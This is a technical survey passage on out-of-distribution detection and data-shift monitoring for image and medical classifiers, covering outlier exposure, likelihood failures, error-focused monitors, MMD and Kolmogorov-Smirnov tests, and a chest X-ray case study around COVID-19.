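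These averages hide large differences between kinds of anomaly. The CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved at detecting CIFAR-10 images, which show different but similar objects: FPR95 went from 64.9% to 62.1%. The scene classifier did not improve at detecting 69 new kinds of scene, with an FPR95 of 87.3% before and 87.5% after. A threshold that caught 95% of those new scenes would also flag nearly nine in ten ordinary ones.

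Auxiliary outliers do not always have to resemble the anomalies in the test. The house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers, yet its FPR95 on icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. But one of the largest gains on near anomalies came where the resemblance was strong. The Tiny ImageNet classifier's FPR95 on other ImageNet classes fell from 67.3% to 11.6% after exposure to thousands of further classes from the same source. Some very strange images stayed hard to detect, apparently because nothing in the auxiliary photographs looked like them. For one kind of pixel noise, the Tiny ImageNet classifier's FPR95 fell only from 51.7% to 49.0%.

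The outliers also need to be varied. CIFAR-10 images were nearly useless as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, presumably because ten classes cover too little. Artificial outliers also did poorly. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to normal images, the classifier learned to recognise that particular noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network trained to produce images just outside the normal data raised FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 32.3% to 37.3%, while real outliers lowered it to 11.8%. Outlier exposure generalises well beyond its training examples, but nobody can tell from those examples which new anomalies it will cover.

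Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to energy by penalising a classifier whenever a normal image had energy above one limit or an outlier had energy below another. On CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 5% of normal images, their detector missed 3.3% of foreign images, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure.

*Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) argues that showing a detector any OOD examples violates the original intention of the task, which was to recognise kinds of input for which one has no examples. This objection is weaker when the auxiliary collection is separate from the test collections, as it was for Hendrycks and colleagues, than when they share a source. Outlier exposure is a good way to use readily available data on known kinds of outlier, but its benchmark results probably overstate how well it would detect a hazard unlike anything on the web.

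### Foreign images that look more probable

A more direct approach is to learn how probable each image is and flag the improbable ones. Some generative models can do this because they assign a probability density to every possible image. The approach needs no labels or outliers, and for a long time it looked like the principled solution.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using a generative model's likelihoods to detect outliers can fail completely. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood it assigned to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to images of house numbers. They measured this in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode one colour value of one pixel, so fewer bits mean higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs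 needed 3.46 bits and house numbers only 2.39. An image has 3,072 colour values, so a house-number image needed on average about 3,300 fewer bits than a new CIFAR-10 photograph.

Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. A model trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and models trained on faces or on ImageNet did the same for house numbers. Averaging five separately trained models didn't help. The effect is not symmetric, because a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

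This happens because, in thousands of dimensions, density can be highest where samples almost never fall. Suppose a model has correctly learned that each of the 3,072 values is independent and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The image with the highest density is a uniform grey, with every value at 0. The model would practically never generate that image, because almost all of its samples have many values well away from 0. Foreign images that stay closer to the average than normal images do will therefore have higher density, even though none of them resembles a normal image.

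Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate condition for this. If the foreign data $q$ and the training data $p^*$ have the same mean $x_0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\},$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariances of the two collections and $\nabla^2 \log p$ is the curvature of the model's log density. Near a peak the curvature is negative. If the foreign data also vary less, the two negative factors multiply to a positive number, and the foreign data get the higher likelihood. In the grey-image example, foreign values with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1 would gain 0.375 per value, or 1,152 in total, measured in natural logarithms.

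Images of house numbers have about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs and a smaller variance, so in the paper's words they "sit inside" the training data. The derivation only covers a simplified version of Glow, but it implies that turning images greyer, which reduces their variance, should raise their likelihood, and a test confirmed this. Images of a single flat colour got the highest likelihood in the test. A covered or broken camera can produce such an image, and a detector based on likelihood might rate it as the most normal input it receives.

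Reversing the score would not fix this. In their paper on outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues tested another density model trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.16 on house numbers, far worse than guessing, but a perfect 1.00 on one kind of random noise, so a reversed detector would catch most house numbers and miss all of that noise. Flagging both unusually low and unusually high likelihoods might catch the noise and the house numbers, but it would do little for CIFAR-100 images, where the AUROC was 0.52 and the likelihoods are much like those of CIFAR-10 images. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 0.76 for house numbers and 0.69 for CIFAR-100, which is still poor.

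### Larger images and pretrained networks

Most of the results so far come from tests on small images with at most a few hundred classes. Sun and colleagues compared the main detectors on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2022, and the detectors ranked differently on the two datasets. The table gives the share of foreign images that each detector missed when it raised false alarms on 5% of normal images. A detector that guessed at random would miss 95%.

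| Detector | Missed, CIFAR-10 classifier | Missed, ImageNet classifier | AUROC, ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 58% | 67% | 0.82 |
| ODIN | 38% | 56% | 0.85 |
| Energy | 38% | 58% | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38% | 87% | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbours | 29% | 55% | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, contrastive training | 11% | 38% | 0.91 |

Mahalanobis distance did about as well as ODIN and energy on CIFAR-10, but it was barely better than chance on ImageNet and worse than chance on two scene datasets. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of classes and more complex data, which make Gaussian distributions a poor fit.

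With an ordinary classifier, the nearest-neighbour method owed its lead over the confidence score almost entirely to one of the four foreign collections, pictures of textures, where it missed 11% and the confidence score missed 68%. It did slightly worse than the confidence score on photographs of plants and animals and on one of the two scene collections. Contrastive training, which pulls the activations of images in the same class together and pushes different classes apart, brought a more general improvement. Limiting unusually large activations reduced the average miss rate further, from 38% to 26%. About a quarter of the foreign images were still missed, although their categories do not overlap with ImageNet's.

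Comparisons of this kind depend heavily on which out-of-distribution datasets a paper chooses. OpenOOD v1.5, the 2023 benchmark from the first section, reduces this problem by testing many detectors under the same conditions, including at ImageNet scale, and reporting results separately for near and far out-of-distribution images. No detector performed best on all of its datasets. A common protocol makes the ranking fairer, but it does not address Li and colleagues' 2025 objection that these scores measure the wrong thing.

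Improving the network can help more than improving the score. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used vision transformers, a type of network, that others had already trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection with roughly 21,000 kinds of object. They trained these further on CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD pairing on which outlier exposure had barely helped. The best earlier AUROC was about 0.85, while the new networks reached 0.96 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.92 even with the plain confidence score. One or more of the researchers tried the task by hand and also scored about 0.96, so the remaining errors may partly reflect how similar the two collections are.

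This result was an advance, but ImageNet-21k includes cars, ships and dogs, so the CIFAR-10 objects were new only to the final round of training. A further experiment suggests that the first round mattered. A similar transformer first trained on the same images without their labels reached only 0.89, while one trained with the labels reached 0.93 at about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100. A truly new kind of object would not have appeared in the first round of training either.

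Fort and colleagues also tested detection on bacterial DNA, which is closer to the hoped-for use, catching new or engineered microorganisms. They trained a classifier on 250-letter DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, then tested how well 60 classes discovered after 2016 could be picked out. Pretraining on unlabelled DNA raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector from 0.65 to 0.77, which is still weak. Its alarms would also be hard to use, because 60–80% of the sequences in real samples can come from classes that nobody has studied. Even a perfect detector would flag most of such a sample, and presumably most of those bacteria are harmless.

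Giving a detector examples of the anomalies helps a lot. When Fort and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 system one image of each CIFAR-10 class, the AUROC rose from 0.96 to 0.99. They suggest that a company could collect a few known outliers, or add each anomaly to the training data after catching it. This is sensible, but a detector that has examples of the classes it must catch is an ordinary classifier with extra classes, and its score doesn't show how well it would detect a new kind of anomaly the first time one appears.

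Vision-language models need only the names of the anomalies. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, measures how well an image matches any phrase. Fort and colleagues gave it the names of the normal classes and the names of the foreign ones. For each image, they turned the matches into probabilities with a softmax and used the total probability of the foreign names as the detector score. With both lists and no further training on either dataset, CLIP separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.95. For house numbers, using the single word "number" as the foreign list raised the AUROC from 0.93 to nearly 1.

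An operator could use this to describe hazards in plain words and start watching for them the same day, without collecting any pictures. For hazards that nobody has thought to name, the relevant figure is CLIP's AUROC of 0.69 on CIFAR-10 when it had only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes.

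## What a perfect novelty detector would still miss

A detector that flagged every out-of-distribution image and no others would still let through all of the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. It would also reject unfamiliar images that the classifier could have labelled correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters. They argue that a safety monitor exists to catch a model's wrong answers, and that novelty is only a proxy for these.

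### Wrong answers as the target

Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to an input $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

and every other input is out-of-model-scope. An ideal monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside the scope. The scope belongs to one trained model, so it changes if the developers retrain the model, even on the same data. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, made a similar proposal, to detect whatever a deployed model gets wrong regardless of the cause.

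This definition changes only the test of a detector's success. Confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance can all serve as scores for detecting errors.

If a detector's job is to flag the classifier's wrong answers, nobody has to decide how different an image must be to count as OOD. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the photographs stop being in-distribution, but each of the classifier's answers is either right or wrong. Flagging wrong answers and flagging OOD images are most alike for new kinds of object, which the classifier always gets wrong.

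### Grading the perfect detector

The brightness figures show what a perfect OOD detector would achieve on 1,000 normal photographs and 1,000 at the third brightness level, if all the brightened ones count as OOD.

| | Normal photographs | Brightened photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 937 | 552 |
| Errors | 63 | 448 |
| Action of a perfect OOD detector | accepts all | rejects all |

The detector catches 448 of the 511 errors, a recall of 88%. But it also rejects 552 correct answers, so its precision is only 45%.

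A perfect detector would still be useful. Without it, 26% of the classifier's answers are wrong. Among the answers the detector accepts, 6.3% are wrong, which is the rate the developers would have measured in testing. A perfect OOD detector can thus keep a model's error rate from rising above its tested level when conditions change, but it can't reduce the rate below that level.

The equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar images also makes the detector look more useful than it would be if unfamiliar images were rare. Suppose that only 100 out of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and all of these show new kinds of object. The classifier gets those 100 wrong, along with about 624 of the 9,900 familiar images. A perfect OOD detector would then catch only 14% of the errors. This percentage falls as unfamiliar images become rarer, because a larger share of the errors happen on familiar ones.

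Guérin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a larger scale. They used classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and paired each of these three collections with nine OOD datasets:

- three collections of new kinds of object or scene
- three covariate shifts, made by brightening, blurring or pixelating the normal images
- three sets of adversarial images

That makes 27 OOD datasets and, with two network architectures, 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect detector by looking up the answer for each image.

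For new kinds of object, the perfect detector's precision was always 100%, but its median recall was below 93%, so it typically missed more than 7% of the errors. For covariate shifts and adversarial images, recall was lower and precision was substantially lower.

A perfect OOD detector misses more errors when the classifier is weaker. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports that these pretrained networks correctly classify about 93% of normal images on CIFAR-10 and 73% on CIFAR-100. With equal numbers of familiar and new objects, a perfect detector would catch about 93% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 79% on CIFAR-100.

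Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Four use either confidence or energy, with or without a step that clips unusually large activations. The fifth uses Mahalanobis distance. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the activations of the training images and rejects any input whose activations fall outside them. The paper compares the monitors in pairs across all 54 scenarios with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one monitor beats another so consistently that chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper doesn't report how often the best OOD detector was also the best error detector.

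Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images, and the benefit of clipping was clearer for errors. This is good evidence that a safety team could choose the wrong monitor by relying on a novelty benchmark, though it doesn't show how much the wrong choice would matter. The researchers also gave every monitor except Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold, an unrealistic advantage by using the threshold that worked best in hindsight.

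Grading by errors also suggested a small improvement. One of the classifiers mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and such images often lie far from the rest of their class, which stretches the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues left out mislabelled training images, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and precision stayed at about 68%.

### Questions that only resemble novelty

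We may also be unable to build a perfect OOD detector. Li and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier measure the wrong thing. Distance-based detectors measure whether an input's activations are far from those of the training data, and confidence-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Neither measurement establishes whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

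First, the activations may not contain the necessary information. This is why Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance at detecting dogs from the activations of the first section's classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The classifier was about 95% accurate on its three classes, but its activations for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats.

To test this on larger networks, Li and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers and trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on activations from both the normal images and one foreign collection. They then tested it on other images from the same two sources. The oracle still could not clearly separate normal images from the hardest foreign ones. Because a real detector never sees the foreign images in advance, Li and colleagues treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those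 activations. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, though, because a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't.

Second, a detector may fail to use the relevant information even when the network's activations contain it. Li and colleagues reduced the activations to a few directions and used the foreign images to choose how many to keep. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions depended on the collection of foreign images. For one network, the directions that worked best for new ImageNet objects made the detector worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs.

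Another problem with using confidence to detect novelty is that a classifier can be unsure about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a dog on a sofa, and more than one label may be correct. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about these photographs than about others. Detectors distinguished them from pictures of new kinds of object with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

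Classifiers can also be confident about inputs unlike their training data. After training on cars and trucks, a small network labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. ImageNet classifiers were so confident about pictures of stripes that the detectors did no better than chance at telling them from normal images. Across 14 networks and three collections of foreign images, detection based on the confidence score missed 66.5% of the foreign images at a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of normal ones.

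The two critiques disagree about what counts as a failure. Li and colleagues treat an alarm on an ambiguous but familiar photograph as a mistake, while Guérin and colleagues consider it useful whenever the classifier would have given the wrong answer. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar overlap in classifiers trained on partly incorrect labels, where some low-confidence errors on familiar images get the same scores as unfamiliar images. A novelty detector can't use these scores to separate the two, but an error monitor should reject both.

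Li and colleagues give a language example of the reverse case. They gave sentence pairs based on image captions to a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The detectors missed at least 95% of these pairs, which is no better than guessing. But the new pairs use the same three labels, so the model may well have answered many of them correctly, in which case failing to flag those pairs did no harm.

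### Outliers, ensembles and scale

Li and colleagues considered several popular remedies and found that none removes the basic problem. Outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 classifier detect most kinds of new object, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shifts, such as the same kinds of object photographed for another collection, and accuracy fell on normal images too. The original work on outlier exposure had found almost no loss of accuracy on normal images, so the size of this side effect probably depends on the training setup.

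Adding an explicit "something else" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but it failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Ensembles train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In theory, the total uncertainty about a label $y$ splits into two parts:

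$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters of one plausible model, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual models, and the second measures disagreement between them. If two models each give cat and dog a probability of 50%, all the uncertainty is in the first term. If one is certain of cat and the other of dog, all the uncertainty is in the second term.

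Disagreement between models can signal novelty, because the models have no shared evidence about inputs unlike their training data. Li and colleagues object that with enough normal data, the range of plausible models shrinks until they all agree, even about an aeroplane that is unlike anything in that data. In a small experiment that modelled uncertainty only in a network's last layer, detection got worse as the amount of training data grew. This is a strong argument in principle against using disagreement to measure novelty, but weaker evidence about real ensembles, whose members differ in every layer and never see unlimited data.

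Knowing the exact probability density of normal inputs doesn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is foreign depend on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign inputs have mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the normal data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, flags larger numbers and reaches 0.92. The wrong model does better only because its error happens to suit these foreign inputs, and it would do terribly if their mean were −2 instead.

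Scale helps more than the other remedies. With false alarms set at 5% of normal images, the confidence score missed 83% of new ImageNet objects with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56% with ViT-G/14, a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with the large network, the oracle's error stayed above 5%, and the best real detector did clearly worse. Some of the biggest gains came from networks pretrained on data that included ImageNet-21k, the source of the supposedly new objects. Better classifiers are also not always better detectors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 models and found that beyond a baseline level of accuracy, more sophisticated training sometimes made OOD detection worse.

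### In defence of novelty detection

Balachandran's *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to Li and colleagues and calls the two papers complementary. In 19 tests on seven datasets, a supervised classifier separated familiar from foreign inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without foreign examples matched the classifier. This supports the view that detectors often have the information they need but lack a way to identify which part of it matters.

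Balachandran also found that a flawed test can make a detector look much worse than it is. On a set of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The documents meant to be out-of-distribution were memos, but the training data also contained memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

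The oracle may also set an unfairly high standard. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted a similar linear detector to the activations of ImageNet classifiers. Its AUROC was 0.989 when its training examples included other images from the foreign collection being tested, but 0.917 when they came only from other foreign collections. A simple score that used no foreign images reached 0.891. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, the fitted detector fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the simple score's 0.808. Most of the fitted detector's advantage came from recognising a particular collection. An oracle trained the same way probably has this advantage too, so no detector that must handle unforeseen inputs could match part of its lead over real detectors. Existing detectors therefore look closer to what is achievable, although the result also supports the claim that useful features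 differ between collections.

*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, found that detectors distinguished familiar from unfamiliar materials better in settings where the model's errors grew more. If this holds elsewhere, the shifts that detectors miss will tend to be the less harmful ones. But detection was poor overall. In three of the benchmark's five tasks, even a linear classifier trained on examples of both kinds of material did no better than chance on average.

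Measuring errors directly also requires correct answers. These are easy to get for benchmark images, and a safety team can get them for any change in conditions it can simulate. For a hazard nobody has foreseen, there may be no correct answers until after the harm has occurred. The team can at least set a novelty threshold using only normal inputs.

Tuning a monitor on known errors can also produce one that rejects every input. Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds by maximising F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, and in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting monitor rejected every test image. This can happen when most of the tuning examples are errors. If 90% are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 90% and a high F1 of 0.95.

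A system can use both kinds of monitor. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) propose combining them for software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. One monitor checks that the aircraft is operating in the conditions the software was designed for, another looks for unfamiliar images, and a third looks for signs of error in the model's internal states or outputs. The third task is the hardest because it requires detecting failures on images that look familiar and appear to fall within the design conditions.

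*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) suggests one way to build such a monitor. Researchers identify the internal features that the model relies on, and the monitor discards any prediction made when those features are absent. The monitor doesn't need to know the correct answers during the flight, and it could catch a confident error on an ordinary-looking image, but not if all the usual features are present.

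## Hospital data: testing whether a whole dataset has shifted

Hospitals replace scanners, change laboratory suppliers and treat different patients in winter than in summer. Such changes can alter the data that reach a medical model even when no single record looks odd. A two-sample test compares batches of recent and older data to find out whether both could have come from the same source. It produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the source had not changed. Researchers usually raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%, so one test in 20 gives a false alarm when nothing has changed.

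### Three ways to compare old and new data

For a single measurement, such as a blood value, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two groups at every possible cut-off. If $F_{\text{old}}(z)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(z)$ are the shares of patients with values up to $z$, the test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$Z = \sup_z |F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)|.$$

Suppose 30% of 200 old patients and 45% of 200 new ones have a value below 100, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap. Then $Z$ is 0.15. With groups of this size, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is about 0.136, so the test raises an alarm.

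Medical records contain many measurements, and testing each one at the 5% level produces too many false alarms. With 32 independent measurements, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, about 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so only a p-value below 0.05/32 (about 0.0016) on at least one measurement triggers an alarm. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%, but it makes each test less sensitive. In the example, the threshold for $Z$ rises to about 0.189, so the gap of 0.15 no longer triggers an alarm.

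Separate tests also miss changes in how features go together. If older patients used to get low doses of a drug and now get high ones, the overall distributions of age and dose may both stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this problem by comparing whole records. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are, such as

$$k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/\sigma}.$$

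The kernel equals 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for very different ones. With $m$ old records $x_i$ and $n$ new records $x'_j$, the usual estimate is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x'_j).$$

This is the average similarity among old records, plus the average similarity among new ones, minus twice the average similarity between old and new. If the source hasn't changed, these terms roughly cancel.

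For example, suppose two old records have the values 0 and 1, and two new ones have the values 2 and 4. The median distance between the four values is 2, so $\sigma = 2$. The similarity is 0.607 within the old pair and 0.135 within the new pair, and it averages 0.188 between the groups. MMD² is therefore 0.607 + 0.135 − 0.377 = 0.365.

The p-value comes from shuffling the records between the two groups many times and counting how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Four records can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The other two splits give 0.163 and −0.528, so the real split has the highest value of the three and the p-value is 1/3. No result from four records could give a lower p-value, so they can't provide strong evidence of a shift.

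Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, using half of each batch for training and the other half for testing. If the source hasn't changed, the classifier can do no better than chance, and its accuracy should be near 50%. With 100 test records, 62 correct answers would be surprising, because chance produces a result at least that good only about 1% of the time. With 20 test records, a similar accuracy wouldn't be surprising, because chance produces 12 or more correct answers about 25% of the time. Staff can also inspect the new records that the classifier most confidently labels as new.

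### Compressing the data first

Images contain too many numbers to compare directly. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so with the Bonferroni correction, at least one of them would need a p-value below about 0.000016 for the test to detect a shift. Kernel tests such as MMD also lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Researchers therefore reduce each image to a short list of numbers before testing. They can use principal components (the directions in which the data vary most), random projections, or an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and roughly reconstructs it from them).

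The deployed classifier can also be used to detect a shift. Its ten class probabilities summarize each photograph, and the test compares recent probabilities with older ones. If a hospital's model used to assign a high probability of pneumonia to 8% of X-rays and now does so for 15%, something has probably changed. This method, called black box shift detection, needs no new labels or second model.

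Any compression can hide a shift, because many different images produce the same short list of numbers. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) think this is unlikely to matter unless an adversary designs the shift, and they do not offer their methods as a defence in that case.

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They simulated shifts using noise, adversarial images, missing classes, and images that were rotated, moved and zoomed. Most shifts came in several strengths and affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. The tests used between 10 and 10,000 new images, and the researchers repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data. The table gives the average share of shifts that each method detected with the false alarm rate set at 5%.

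| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, separate tests | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

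Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the classifier's probabilities did best overall. They beat the next-best method by 9 percentage points at 1,000 images but only 2 points at 10,000. The simple separate tests did about as well as MMD despite the harsh correction for multiple testing. The classifier trained to tell old data from new needed far more data, partly because it uses half of the data for training.

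The average combines very different results for different shifts. When the new data contained only zeros (or, for photographs, only the first class) and some of the images were also distorted, the best method detected the change every time with 20 images. With 10,000 images, it detected slight noise only 10% of the time, and detected that examples of one class were missing 70% of the time. Detecting a shift about half the time took 50 images when half of them had changed, and about 1,000 when only 10% had. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using outlier detection instead when so few images have changed.

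Some detected shifts were harmless. The tests found a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, which are supposed to come from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and the p-value for that difference was $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$. The difference did not harm the digit classifier's performance. Rabanser and colleagues propose judging whether a shift is harmful by labelling the images that look most typical of the new data and checking the model's answers on them. This requires 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling every image, but someone still has to provide them.

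### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods on a real shift. It used a classifier for 14 findings and 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. In March 2020, COVID-19 made previously uncommon lung patterns frequent in the X-rays and reduced the number of people who came in with other diseases.

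The main detector combined an autoencoder's summary of each image with the classifier's 14 outputs, and used MMD to compare batches. Each batch had 500 images from a period of about a month, with a month's gap between the old and new periods. The detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with some delay. The classifier's average AUROC hardly changed during this time.

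Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking a model's performance is a poor way to detect a change in its inputs. The AUROC may have stayed stable because the classifier worked well on the new patients, in which case the detected shift was harmless. Or the average may have hidden a problem, because it covers only the 14 findings that the model was built to predict and doesn't measure performance on any other disease. The labels also came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and that program could have become less accurate during the pandemic. In simulated shifts between two hospital sites, the aggregate scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more.

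The alarm would probably not have protected any patients by itself. Kore and colleagues note that the changes were obvious to human radiologists, who did not have to wait for a batch of 500 images. The alarm would be more useful for triggering a new evaluation when nobody has noticed a change. Suppose a hospital checks its model each month on 90 men and 10 women, to match its patients, and finds errors for 7 of the men and 2 of the women, an error rate of 9%. If the hospital's patients then become 90% women, a check on 90 men and 10 women will still show 9%, but the true rate will be about 19%. An alarm about the patient mix would prompt the hospital to change its sample.

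More gradual changes were much harder to detect. With 4,000 images in each batch, the detector picked up the change when an extra 5% of the new batch were patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 the increase had to reach 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. An increase in male patients had to reach 40%, and with 500 images the detector missed even larger increases. A large radiology department may take 4,000 chest X-rays in a few days, but a small one can need months to take that many.

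### Changes that the model ignores

Ideally an alarm would respond only to changes that make the model worse. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, showed how far ordinary tests are from this. The last layer of a classifier multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get its outputs. Any change $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ leaves every output as it was, since

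$$W(h+\delta) = Wh.$$

The two chest X-ray classifiers in the study each had 1,024 activations and 18 outputs, so the activations could move in more than 1,000 independent directions without affecting any output. When Badea and colleagues moved the activations in one of these directions, an MMD test on the activations raised an alarm in all six trials, although no output had changed, while a test on five of the outputs did not raise an alarm in any of them.

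They then applied 30 realistic or artificial changes to the images, such as blur, rotation and lower contrast. The test on activations raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. The more sensitive test did not generally predict harm better. When harm was measured as a worse Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities), the best predictor was the average change in those probabilities. When harm was measured as a lower AUROC, that predictor did worse than always guessing the average harm, and the MMD test on activations did best. Both classifiers were mediocre, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but two better ones gave the same result for changes that leave the outputs unchanged. A hospital would therefore have to decide which kind of error matters before it chooses a monitor.

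Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a test around the model's ability to generalise. They call a covariate shift harmful if it may make the model's answers unreliable. Their method, the Detectron, works like this:

1. Train new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the old data but to disagree with it on the new, unlabelled data.
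2. Do the same with a fresh batch from the old source in place of the new data, many times over, to learn how much disagreement is normal.
3. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new data exceeds 95% of the normal results.

The weights prioritize agreement on the old data. With ten new scans, each disagreement is worth 1/11 of a point and each agreement on an old scan is worth a full point, so disagreeing on all ten new scans is worth less than agreeing on one old scan. If the old data largely determine the right answers for the new scans, the classifiers can't disagree much without losing accuracy. The old data provide little reason to trust the deployed model on the new scans if the classifiers can disagree on them freely.

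The Detectron needs very few examples. When the task was to find metastases in tissue slides, it detected a shift to a different hospital in 97% of trials with ten images, compared with 42% for the best earlier method and 16% for black box shift detection. On heart disease records from other countries, it detected 45% of shifts with ten patients, compared with 15% for the best earlier methods, though one of those methods did almost as well with 50 patients. Accuracy fell in all of these datasets, so the comparison shows that the test is sensitive to harmful shifts, but not how often it flags harmless ones.

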